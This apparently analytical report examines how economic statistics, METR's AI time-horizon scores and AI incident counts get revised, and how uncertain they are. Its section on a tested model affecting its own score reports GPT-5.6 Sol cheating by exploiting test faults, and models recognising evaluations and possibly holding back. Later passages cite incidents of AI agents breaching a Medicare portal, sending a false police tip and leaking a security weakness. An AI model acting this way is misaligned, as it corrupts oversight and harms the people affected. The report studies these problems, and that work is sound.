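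The 1984 paper found the opposite for the money supply, whose first releases behaved like measurements with error. Mankiw and Shapiro suggested that the difference came from how the two publishers worked. Staff at the agency that compiles GNP meet to adjust the estimates before release, whereas the Federal Reserve both measures the money supply and tries to control it, and so may be reluctant to use judgement. Kavajecz and Collins (1995), in *Rationality of Preliminary Money Stock Estimates*, instead traced the predictable revisions to the Federal Reserve's seasonal adjustment procedure. In their data, only the seasonally adjusted figures had predictable revisions.

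Predictability also varies between countries. Faust, Rogers and Wright (2000), in *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements*, ran the news regression for seven large economies, using data from as early as 1965 up to 1997. To test whether a user could have benefited from it, they estimated the regression for each quarter on earlier data only, added the predicted revision to the first release, and compared the result with the final figure. The table shows five of the countries.

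| Country | β | Signal weight (1 + β) | Mean squared error of first release | Mean squared error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Canada | −0.39 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Japan | −0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| United Kingdom | −0.52 | 0.48 | 1.30 | 0.62 |
| Italy | −0.64 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

In the UK the correction halved the squared error. The UK's α was 0.44, so a first report that the economy had shrunk by 1% in a quarter was best read as almost no change (0.44 − 0.48 = −0.04). In the United States the same procedure made the estimates slightly worse. The gains were statistically significant only for Japan and the UK. They are probably slightly overstated, because Faust and colleagues assumed that final figures arrive after a year, and some corrections take much longer.

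Later work is less favourable to the US figures. Aruoba (2008), in *Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved*, found that revisions to major US series do not average zero and can be predicted from information available at the first release. Some of the bias researchers find in hindsight may come from later changes in definitions, which Croushore notes nobody could have predicted. He still counts Aruoba's work among the few studies that predicted revisions with information available at the time, though he thinks US revisions are predictable only to a limited extent.

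A predictable pattern in revisions can also disappear once the publisher learns of it. Croushore reports that this happened with US industrial production after the Federal Reserve changed how it compiled the figures. A slope estimated on old revisions may therefore be out of date.

### Are revisions getting smaller?

Revisions to output and inflation can be predicted from the first release. *How Data Revisions and Uncertainty Affect Monetary Policy* (Lubik and Titcomb, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond brief, compares first releases with final values since the 1960s.

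| Series | Period | Average revision | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, percentage points at an annual rate | 1965–1983 | 0.69 | 2.74 |
| | 1983–2025 | 0.35 | 1.55 |
| Consumer price inflation (PCE index), percentage points | 1965–2000 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| | 2000–2025 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Payroll employment, thousands of jobs | 1964–1983 | 35.7 | 116.3 |
| | 2000–2025 | 0.8 | 106.0 |

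First estimates of GDP growth are still too low by an average of about a third of a percentage point. Revisions to inflation show almost no bias. Employment revisions now average close to zero, but their spread has hardly changed, and consecutive revisions tend to go in the same direction. Lubik and Titcomb conclude that they are partly predictable.

A run of revisions in the same direction helps a forecaster only if one revision is known before the next figure comes out. Mankiw and Shapiro made this point about GNP, where the final correction can take years, so a run of errors becomes visible only after it has ended.

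The annual "benchmark" revision of US employment shows that a short run of past revisions may be a poor guide to the size of the next one, even when it gives the right direction. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics checks its survey of employers against unemployment insurance filings, which cover nearly all workers. Pinheiro and Quinlan (2026), in *BLS Benchmark Revisions*, found that between 2010 and 2025 past benchmark revisions contained information about future ones. The bureau cut its job figures by 598,000 for the year to March 2024 and by 898,000 for the following year. According to Axios' *The labor market's quiet upgrade* (2026), many analysts expected another cut, but by June the insurance records no longer pointed to one. The preliminary revision in August was a cut, but of only 79,000, as Baker (2026) reported in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*.

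Response rates for these surveys have also fallen. In a 2025 letter, the San Francisco Fed reported that the rate for the employment survey had dropped from about 60% before the pandemic to below 45%. Since 2022, however, the typical change between the first and second releases has been close to its 1990–2019 average, and revisions to the consumer price index (CPI) have also returned to normal. The San Francisco Fed took this as reassurance that the data had not become noisier.

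The employment result supports that conclusion better than the CPI result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics never revises the unadjusted CPI, and normally revises the seasonally adjusted CPI only to update the seasonal adjustment, so errors caused by missing replies would stay in the index without producing a revision. Even for employment, the comparison can miss an error that the first two releases share, for example if the firms that stopped replying differ from the rest.

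### Which AI indicators could support the test?

The regressions need data on many revisions. In the worked example (*k* = 0.8), β is −0.2 and its standard error is about 0.4/√*N* for *N* independent revisions. With 30 revisions, the standard error is about 0.07, and the test would usually detect the noise. With five, it is about 0.18, too large to distinguish the slope from zero.

Testing whether revisions can be predicted also requires a final value that users accept, and even in economics the choice of that value is partly a convention. Croushore gives the example of US consumer spending growth in the second quarter of 1973. The first release was 0.8%. Later revisions took it as low as −1.3%, and the figure was still changing in 2003, when it became −0.2%. Researchers therefore choose a cut-off date. Mankiw and Shapiro, for example, used the figures as they stood in February 1985.

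Monthly counts of AI incidents could meet both conditions. Five years of counts would provide 60 revisions, though neighbouring months may share errors. Researchers could agree to treat the count two years after each month as final. Someone would have to save the old counts, and the definition of an incident would have to stay the same. The revisions would probably fit neither model, because late reports mostly add incidents. If a database has recorded 80% of each month's incidents when it first publishes the count, the later revision adds a quarter of that first count. β is +0.25 in this case, and users should raise the first count instead of discounting it.

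Capability scores meet neither condition. Evaluators rarely revise them, and one correction often changes many scores at once. All the changes in METR's March correction came from the same mistake, so a researcher can learn about only one error from them, however many models were affected. The scores also have no final value, because the latest score is only another estimate.

Researchers can still check whether corrections have tended to go in one direction by counting each separate cause once and recording whether fixing it raised or lowered the scores. If both directions are equally likely, five corrections will all go the same way about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. Researchers would therefore need at least six separate corrections, all in the same direction, to have reasonable evidence of bias. If a mistake raised some scores and lowered others, they would need to check separately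 whether correcting it lowered the highest scores most, as noise would lead them to expect.

An evaluator can estimate the signal weight without any revisions by testing a group of models twice, with different tasks of the same kind and independent errors. Each score is *x* plus its own error, so the covariance between the two sets of scores is var(*x*), and their correlation is var(*x*) / (var(*x*) + var(*e*)), which is *k*. If the evaluator reused the same tasks, errors due to the choice of tasks would appear in both sets and make the scores look more reliable than they are.

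The choice of models also affects *k*. A group that runs from very weak to very strong models has a large var(*x*), which pushes *k* towards 1 even if the test can't separate two similar models. To decide how much to trust a surprising score for a new model, the evaluator should first subtract the trend from the scores and calculate the correlation from what remains.

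## How late, uncertain and unstable are measures of AI capability?

When METR measures a model, it usually publishes the time horizon within three months of the model's release, but the figure for a leading model can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Researchers are much more certain about how fast horizons are growing. METR's series is a good test case because METR publishes its data, its code and a dated log of changes, so others have been able to recalculate the results.

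### How METR reads a horizon off the curve

METR's formula for a model's success rate is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *d*)^β

*d* is again the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The odds are even when *d* equals *h*, so the fitted curve crosses 50% at a task length of *h*.

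For Claude Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes imply that β is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve gives the model a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, just over 80% on a one-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours in this suite, so it cannot measure the task length at which the success rate falls well below 37%.

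The suite METR used for this figure has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. A task from a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so that large families don't dominate the result. For each AI model, METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. To get a 95% confidence interval, it then repeats the calculation on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

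The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately, and failures on easy tasks can change the horizon. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a strong model fails a few of them, the best-fitting curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% success at a longer task length.

A model's estimated time horizon can fall even when its results improve on some tasks and worsen on none. METR showed this by editing Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. In a January note, METR explained that improving on hard tasks can also lower a model's 80% horizon.

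METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. Reasonable methods gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of two. A method that gave every AI model the same β best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. It put Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over eight hours, about 30% below the official figure.

### How long the figures take to appear

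The table compares developers' release dates for six models with the dates in METR's update log. The last column shows how much the longest horizons would grow during the delay if they doubled every 129 days.

| Model | Released | METR published | Delay in days | Growth in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 | 6% |
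| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 | 51% |

METR publishes its capability figure for a model a median of 20 days after the model's release. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Staff connect the model to software that lets it use tools, start about 1,000 attempts, restart those that break, and check suspicious successes by hand. METR could publish a figure for o3 on the day of its release only because it had tested the model beforehand.

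METR has not published figures for some models, such as GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited staff and prioritizes evaluations that people will use to assess risks from AI systems acting on their own, so a missing figure is not evidence that a model is unremarkable.

METR also added no models to the series for half a year before its November update. The last addition, on 8 May 2026, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and its figure was 196 days old by 20 November. If horizons kept doubling every 129 days, the longest ones nearly tripled in that time, so the age of the newest figure had become a larger source of error than its usual uncertainty.

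Counting from the release date also understates the lag, because developers have their models before the public does. METR tested Mythos Preview in March, but its policy is to publish a model's horizon only once the model is public. For two months, the public series therefore lacked the most capable model METR had tested. Assessing what AI can do inside a company, such as how much it speeds up the company's own research, requires figures for unreleased models too.

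Outside evaluators can sometimes get access to such models, but they may not be able to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to say when a finding depended on redacted material. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Readers learned of that estimate within weeks, but they cannot check it the way they can check a published time horizon.

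### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

Few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence in March, counted 19 software tasks that would take a human more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The confidence interval around its 12-hour time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

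The shallow curve makes this shortage worse. With β at 0.6, doubling the length of a task near the horizon lowers the predicted success rate by only about 10 percentage points. If the estimate depended on those 19 tasks alone, solving one more would raise a model's success rate by about 5 percentage points and its horizon by about 40%. The actual estimate is steadier because it also uses the shorter tasks, but they provide little information about where a strong model starts to fail.

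Running the same tasks more often would not help much either. GPT-5 has a time horizon of a little over two hours. METR reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across METR's data. 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts at a task were independent. A sixth attempt at a task therefore adds little information to the first five, so METR needs more tasks to get a more precise figure.

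The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Under METR's model of the errors, averaging four successful attempts narrows this to a factor of about 1.6. But METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's judgement instead. 80% of such judgements fall within a factor of four. The long tasks, which matter most for the newest models, are more likely to rely on these judgements.

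These errors probably inflate the highest horizons. A task can have one of the longest recorded times because it really is long, or because the people METR timed were slow or the expert guessed too high. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore take less time, on average, than recorded, just as an unusually high reading of a noisy indicator is more likely to be too high than too low. If a model succeeds at a task that METR recorded as 16 hours but that really takes eight, its success counts as a 16-hour one in the calculation.

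METR tried to measure this effect in two ways. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. METR also added artificial noise to the task times, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise. The extrapolation lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers this second method very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

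METR also makes an error with the opposite effect, because it calculates a task's length from people's successful attempts only. Those who gave up would probably have needed longer to finish, so tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%.

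METR's average estimate was that Opus 4.6's horizon should be cut by 25–40% to correct for noise in the task times. Simply multiplying the two corrections would give a result between 23% below the published figure and 10% above it. The top of the range is probably too high, but by less than the noise correction alone suggests.

Who gets timed can matter more than any of these corrections. METR mostly times contractors, who start a task without knowing the code or the project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, compared contractors with the maintainers of METR's own software on a small set of real tasks. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At those ratios, a maintainer would do 12 hours of a contractor's work in between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours. Both figures are valid, but a company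 that reads "12 hours" as 12 hours of its own engineers' work would overestimate what the model can do for it.

### The correction of March 2026

The mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 was in the fitting of the curve. Let *L* stand for how well a curve fits the data. METR had meant to maximise *L*, but its software maximised

10*L* − β²

Subtracting β² penalises steep curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a formula from fitting random quirks in the data too closely. Here it made every model's curve slightly too shallow.

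A shallower curve pushes the 50% point away from the middle of the data. A strong model succeeds at most tasks, so its 50% point lies among the longest ones, and flattening the curve moves that point to even longer tasks. A weak model's 50% point lies among the short tasks and moves to even shorter ones. The mistake therefore made progress look faster than it was. METR fixed it by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

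| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Published on 20 February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours |
| Corrected on 3 March 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was well inside the original interval, and the top of the new interval is still 12 times the bottom. The original interval did not account for a mistake in the method, because every resampled calculation used the same penalty. This mattered little here because the uncertainty from having so few long tasks was much larger. If METR had thousands of tasks, the interval would be narrow, and a mistake of the same size could put the corrected figure outside it.

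After the correction, METR reviewed its method and found that several other reasonable choices would have moved the figure for Opus 4.6 by more than the mistake did. These included using a common slope, leaving out the public tasks and adjusting for noise in the human times. Most lowered the 50% horizon, but it almost always stayed within the published interval.

### The update of November 2026

By spring 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra had written in March that her colleagues might struggle to create software tasks long enough to measure the best models through the end of the year, and guessed that true horizons would pass 100 hours by then.

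On 20 November METR published a new analysis that used more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks it estimated would take humans much longer than those in the old suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months, compared with 129 days, or about 4.2 months, in METR's earlier fit. Over a year, the earlier rate implies a sevenfold increase and the newer one a tenfold.

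METR's first published estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was seven months. Its later estimates fell to 4.2 and then 3.6 months, but the fall can't be attributed to faster progress alone. The seven-month figure was an average over six years, and Kwa and colleagues had already noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR also changed the tasks twice. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 release, reports that the new suite added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. METR would have to measure the same models on both versions to separate faster progress from the effect of changing the test.

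The longer tasks let METR measure models that were too capable for the old suite. But paying several experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive, so METR has to rely more on estimated times, which are its least accurate.

Time horizons also become harder to interpret as tasks get longer. METR requires each task to be a single piece of work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks. Cotra pointed out that most projects lasting months or years can be divided among several people, so there may be few year-long tasks that meet this requirement. If AI systems can manage teams of other AI systems, a model that reliably does two-week tasks might complete much larger projects. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a large team instead of one person.

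Automatic scoring also limits measures of capability. METR's older tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, and developers can train models on such problems far more easily than on work that needs judgement. The November update therefore included tasks whose results people had to assess. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

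Those results show improvement, but ratings like these are too coarse to calculate a doubling time from. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. It may mean that time horizons overstate how useful the models are at work, or that usefulness lags behind capability.

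### When the tested model affects its own score

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different horizons from one set of attempts. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task does not allow. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

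| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure from the three methods is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 129 days, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. By comparison, the March correction changed the figure for Opus 4.6 by the equivalent of about five weeks of progress. A company with a threshold at 13 hours would have to strengthen its safeguards under two of the three methods.

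Each method has a different bias. Counting cheating as failure probably makes the model look weaker than it is, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success makes the model look stronger than it is, because finding a fault in a test doesn't show that the model can do the work. Leaving the attempts out discards results from several of the long tasks that carry the most information, and without them METR had almost no data at the top of the range.

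METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. That was a sensible use of the available evidence, but the conclusion came mostly from what METR would have expected before the test, so a model that really had jumped ahead would have been harder to recognise.

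More attempts would not remove this kind of error, since the model would probably keep cheating. The error may also differ for the next model. METR believes that the rate of cheating depends partly on the wording of the instructions and the software around the model, so two evaluators could get different results from the same model. Results also depend on how much cheating the evaluator detects, because under METR's usual method, any cheating that its reviewers miss counts as success and raises the horizon.

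A related problem is that models could behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, whereas a time horizon measures what it can do.

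The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often this changed its behaviour. It still justifies caution about capability scores. If a model did hold back when it suspected a test, it would score too low on every test it recognised, so agreement between several tests would be weaker evidence than it looks. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. It said it might worry more about a later model that appeared to misbehave much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

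### Why the trend is firmer than the levels

Two reanalyses in autumn 2026 tested how far METR's results depend on its assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve *f*:

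log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β*f*(log *d*)

Here α is the AI model's ability, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. They found that *f* is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for AI models than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

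Horizons that fall within the flat stretch of *f* are also unstable. At the 50% point, *f*(log *h*) equals α/β, so a small error in ability, α, changes log *h* by that error divided by the product of β and the slope of *f*. When the slope is close to zero, a tiny difference in ability becomes a large difference in hours.

Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes differed substantially from METR's, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Their method also outperformed the version of METR's method they used for comparison on all twelve measures of how well each predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

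The best models passed that range some time ago, so the finding mainly changes the earlier values in the series. But nobody knows whether *f* stays straight for tasks longer than those in the old suite. If *f* has another flat stretch at, say, 50 to 200 hours, horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement in the models. A steep stretch would make progress seem to stall. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of task difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, so that readers can see these stretches.

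Nguyen and Fithian also found that, after rescaling, METR's published horizons follow their estimates of ability (α) almost exactly, and more closely than their own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks even where its conversion into hours is inaccurate. They did not dispute the exponential growth.

ErnestScribbler examined the human task times, which METR's calculation treats as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

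The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect their growth. Suppose the true horizon at time *t* is *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*), where *D* is the doubling time, and every published figure is *c* times too high. Then

log₂ *y* = log₂ *h*₀ + log₂ *c* + *t*/*D*

The error *c* moves the whole line up without changing its slope, 1/*D*, so the date at which the line reaches a given level shifts by *D* × log₂ *c*. With *c* = 2.3 and a doubling time *D* between 3.6 months and 129 days, the shift is four to five months. An error that more than doubles a model's horizon therefore has a fairly small effect on an estimate of when models will reach a given horizon. The same error matters a great deal if a rule depends on whether one particular model has passed a fixed number of hours.

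The argument fails if the error changes with the length of the task. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Suppose those people finished 10-hour tasks in half the time that the people who did the 10-minute tasks would have needed. Going from 10 minutes to 10 hours would then be 6.9 doublings on a consistent scale, rather than the apparent 5.9, and a published doubling time of 129 days would correspond to a true one of about 110 days. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

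Cheating could also distort the trend if newer models cheat more than older ones. METR's usual method would then lower the newest models' horizons and make growth look slower. The finding that doubling times shift by less than 10% covers changes to the human times but not changes in how models behave during tests.

Even a reliable estimate of past growth is not enough to predict future growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth curves to the data from METR's January suite. All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different predictions for later models.

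## How complete are recent counts of AI incidents?

Counts of recent AI incidents are far from complete. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, but only 56 of them describe events from those three months. Most of the others describe earlier events, some from years before. A fall in the count for the latest months may only mean that the editors have not yet added all the incidents from that period.

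### How an event becomes an entry

Contributors submit reports, usually news articles, to the AI Incident Database. A human editor then decides whether each report describes a harm or near harm involving an AI system, and whether the database already covers the event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions and 1,460 incidents by spring 2026. 123 named contributors had made 84% of the submissions. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across, so the count depends on what a fairly small group of people reads.

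The OECD's monitor is almost fully automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. About 1,000 clusters a day involve AI. Language models then sort these into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated news, first from a summary of the cluster and then from each article. If the articles receive different labels, the cluster gets the most common one. The software then finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a language model checks whether the new cluster belongs with any of them.

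The monitor runs daily on clusters of articles that are one to four days old. Later articles are likely to start a new entry, so a death can count once when it makes the news and again when the family sues. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found 85 entries from 2024 and 2025, many of them such repeats. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, four individual cases remained.

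The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques with language models. It has been relabelling earlier entries to match, so its past figures can change without any new information about the events.

Editors have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. Editors could count this as one incident or as one per family, and nobody knows exactly when the harm began. The database has a single entry for the scandal. It also has a single entry for a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, because such reports often lack the details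 needed to tell the accidents apart.

A chatbot can fail thousands of users in almost the same way. The AI Incident Database's editors have proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident, which would keep them out of the main count. Under the database's current guide, editors should stop and check more carefully when a case may be a variant or a duplicate, or when its date is disputed.

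Other harms never become entries. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that a backlog of submissions had built up because they described risks that had not yet led to an event. Actual harm can also be missed. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps before it appears in a database: someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and then those running the database have to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes could be missed at several of these steps, especially in a country whose news is not in English.

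Small losses at each step compound. If each of the six steps let through 80% of the cases that reached it, the database would contain 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of all cases. Raising each rate to 85% would increase that share to about 38%, so the count would grow by about 44% even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

### How late are the entries?

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 new entries from May to July with the date of each incident.

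| When the incident happened | Entries | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 15 | 10% |
| June 2026 | 13 | 9% |
| May 2026 | 28 | 19% |
| January–April 2026 | 35 | 24% |
| 2025 | 41 | 28% |
| 2020–2024 | 12 | 8% |
| No date given | 4 | 3% |

This list has about twice as many incidents from May as from June or July, which may partly be because earlier incidents had more time to be added. An incident from early May had almost three months to reach the list, while one from late July had a few days. Atherton notes that several cases involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) happened or received more coverage near the end of July but missed the cut-off.

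Part of May's lead also comes from a single research effort. Fifteen of the entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and eight of those describe incidents in May. Atherton had seen reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, so he looked more closely at local news and then worked backwards in time, which also led him to six incidents from 2025. Kosovo now accounts for 14 of the 25 entries in the roundup's political influence category. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of frequency, and other small countries may have had just as many incidents that nobody looked for.

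The list gives a rough estimate of how complete the recent months are. If the number of incidents and the speed of recording stay steady, the share of new entries that come from the latest three months equals the share of those months' incidents already in the database. That share is 56 of the 144 dated entries, or 39%, so the count for May to July would eventually grow to about 2.6 times its first value. Leaving out Kosovo lowers the share to 37%.

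Neither assumption is quite right. Atherton was also working through older reporting, which makes the recent months look less complete than they are. If incidents are becoming more common, there were fewer old ones left to add, which makes the recent months look more complete than they are. A record of how the counts for earlier months grew over time would allow a better correction.

Waiting a few months makes recent counts more complete, but they still miss many incidents. Mengesha and colleagues' software for analysing the database leaves out the latest three months by default, to allow for late reports. However, at least 60 of the 144 dated entries (42%) arrived more than three months after the incident, and at least 19 arrived more than a year after it.

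Some of the dates are approximate. Eighteen of the incidents are dated the first of a month, compared with about five expected by chance, probably because editors use that date when they don't know the day. This hardly affects a yearly total, but it can put an incident in the wrong month or week. Two entries are dated 1 January 2020, which may mean only that the harm began around that year.

### How a past year's total changes

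The database's total for 2024 grew after Stanford first published it. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) gave 233 incidents, but by July 2025 the total was 265, or 14% higher, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025). Stanford HAI's 2026 edition still gives 233 for 2024, so a reader who compared only the two editions would miss the increase.

The growth rate depends heavily on the figure chosen for 2024. Stanford's count of 362 incidents for 2025 is 55% higher than 233 but only 37% higher than 265. The 55% rate is probably better, because 233 and 362 are both early counts and should be missing similar shares of their years' incidents, whereas 265 includes incidents added over the following months. The roundup for May to July alone would raise the 2025 total from 362 to 403.

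Time horizons should be compared using figures from the same vintage, but doing this with incident counts makes the latest year look too low, because editors have had less time to add incidents to it. It is fairer to compare the two years' counts at the same age, for example three months after each year ended. Even this comparison is unreliable if editors become faster or start searching in new places.

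Counts drawn from the same database also differ. The news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025 (TechRound, 2026), 16 fewer than Stanford. The two may have used the database on different days or applied different rules, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Delays before anyone can record an incident

A database can include an incident only after someone has made it public. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) covers a false tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia police in July and that came to light about two months later. A count of June and July incidents made at the end of July could not have included either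 case.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Most dated from May or June. When a company releases a group of older cases, a count by publication date jumps in the month of release, while a count by incident date rises for the earlier months.

The database adds its own delay, which varies widely. Atherton's list includes a case from 11 July in which OpenAI's models reportedly compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. That case reached the database within three weeks. Another entry covers an incident dated 7 April, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of a security weakness in its test environment on public websites. This entry has a higher number than one for an incident from 24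 July. If editors number entries in the order they add them, the April incident took at least 15 weeks to reach the database.

### What companies must report, and to whom

New laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to governments. The table gives these deadlines as legislators first adopted them. It also gives the deadlines in the July 2025 text of the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act.

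| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread violation or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office |
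| California's SB-53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |

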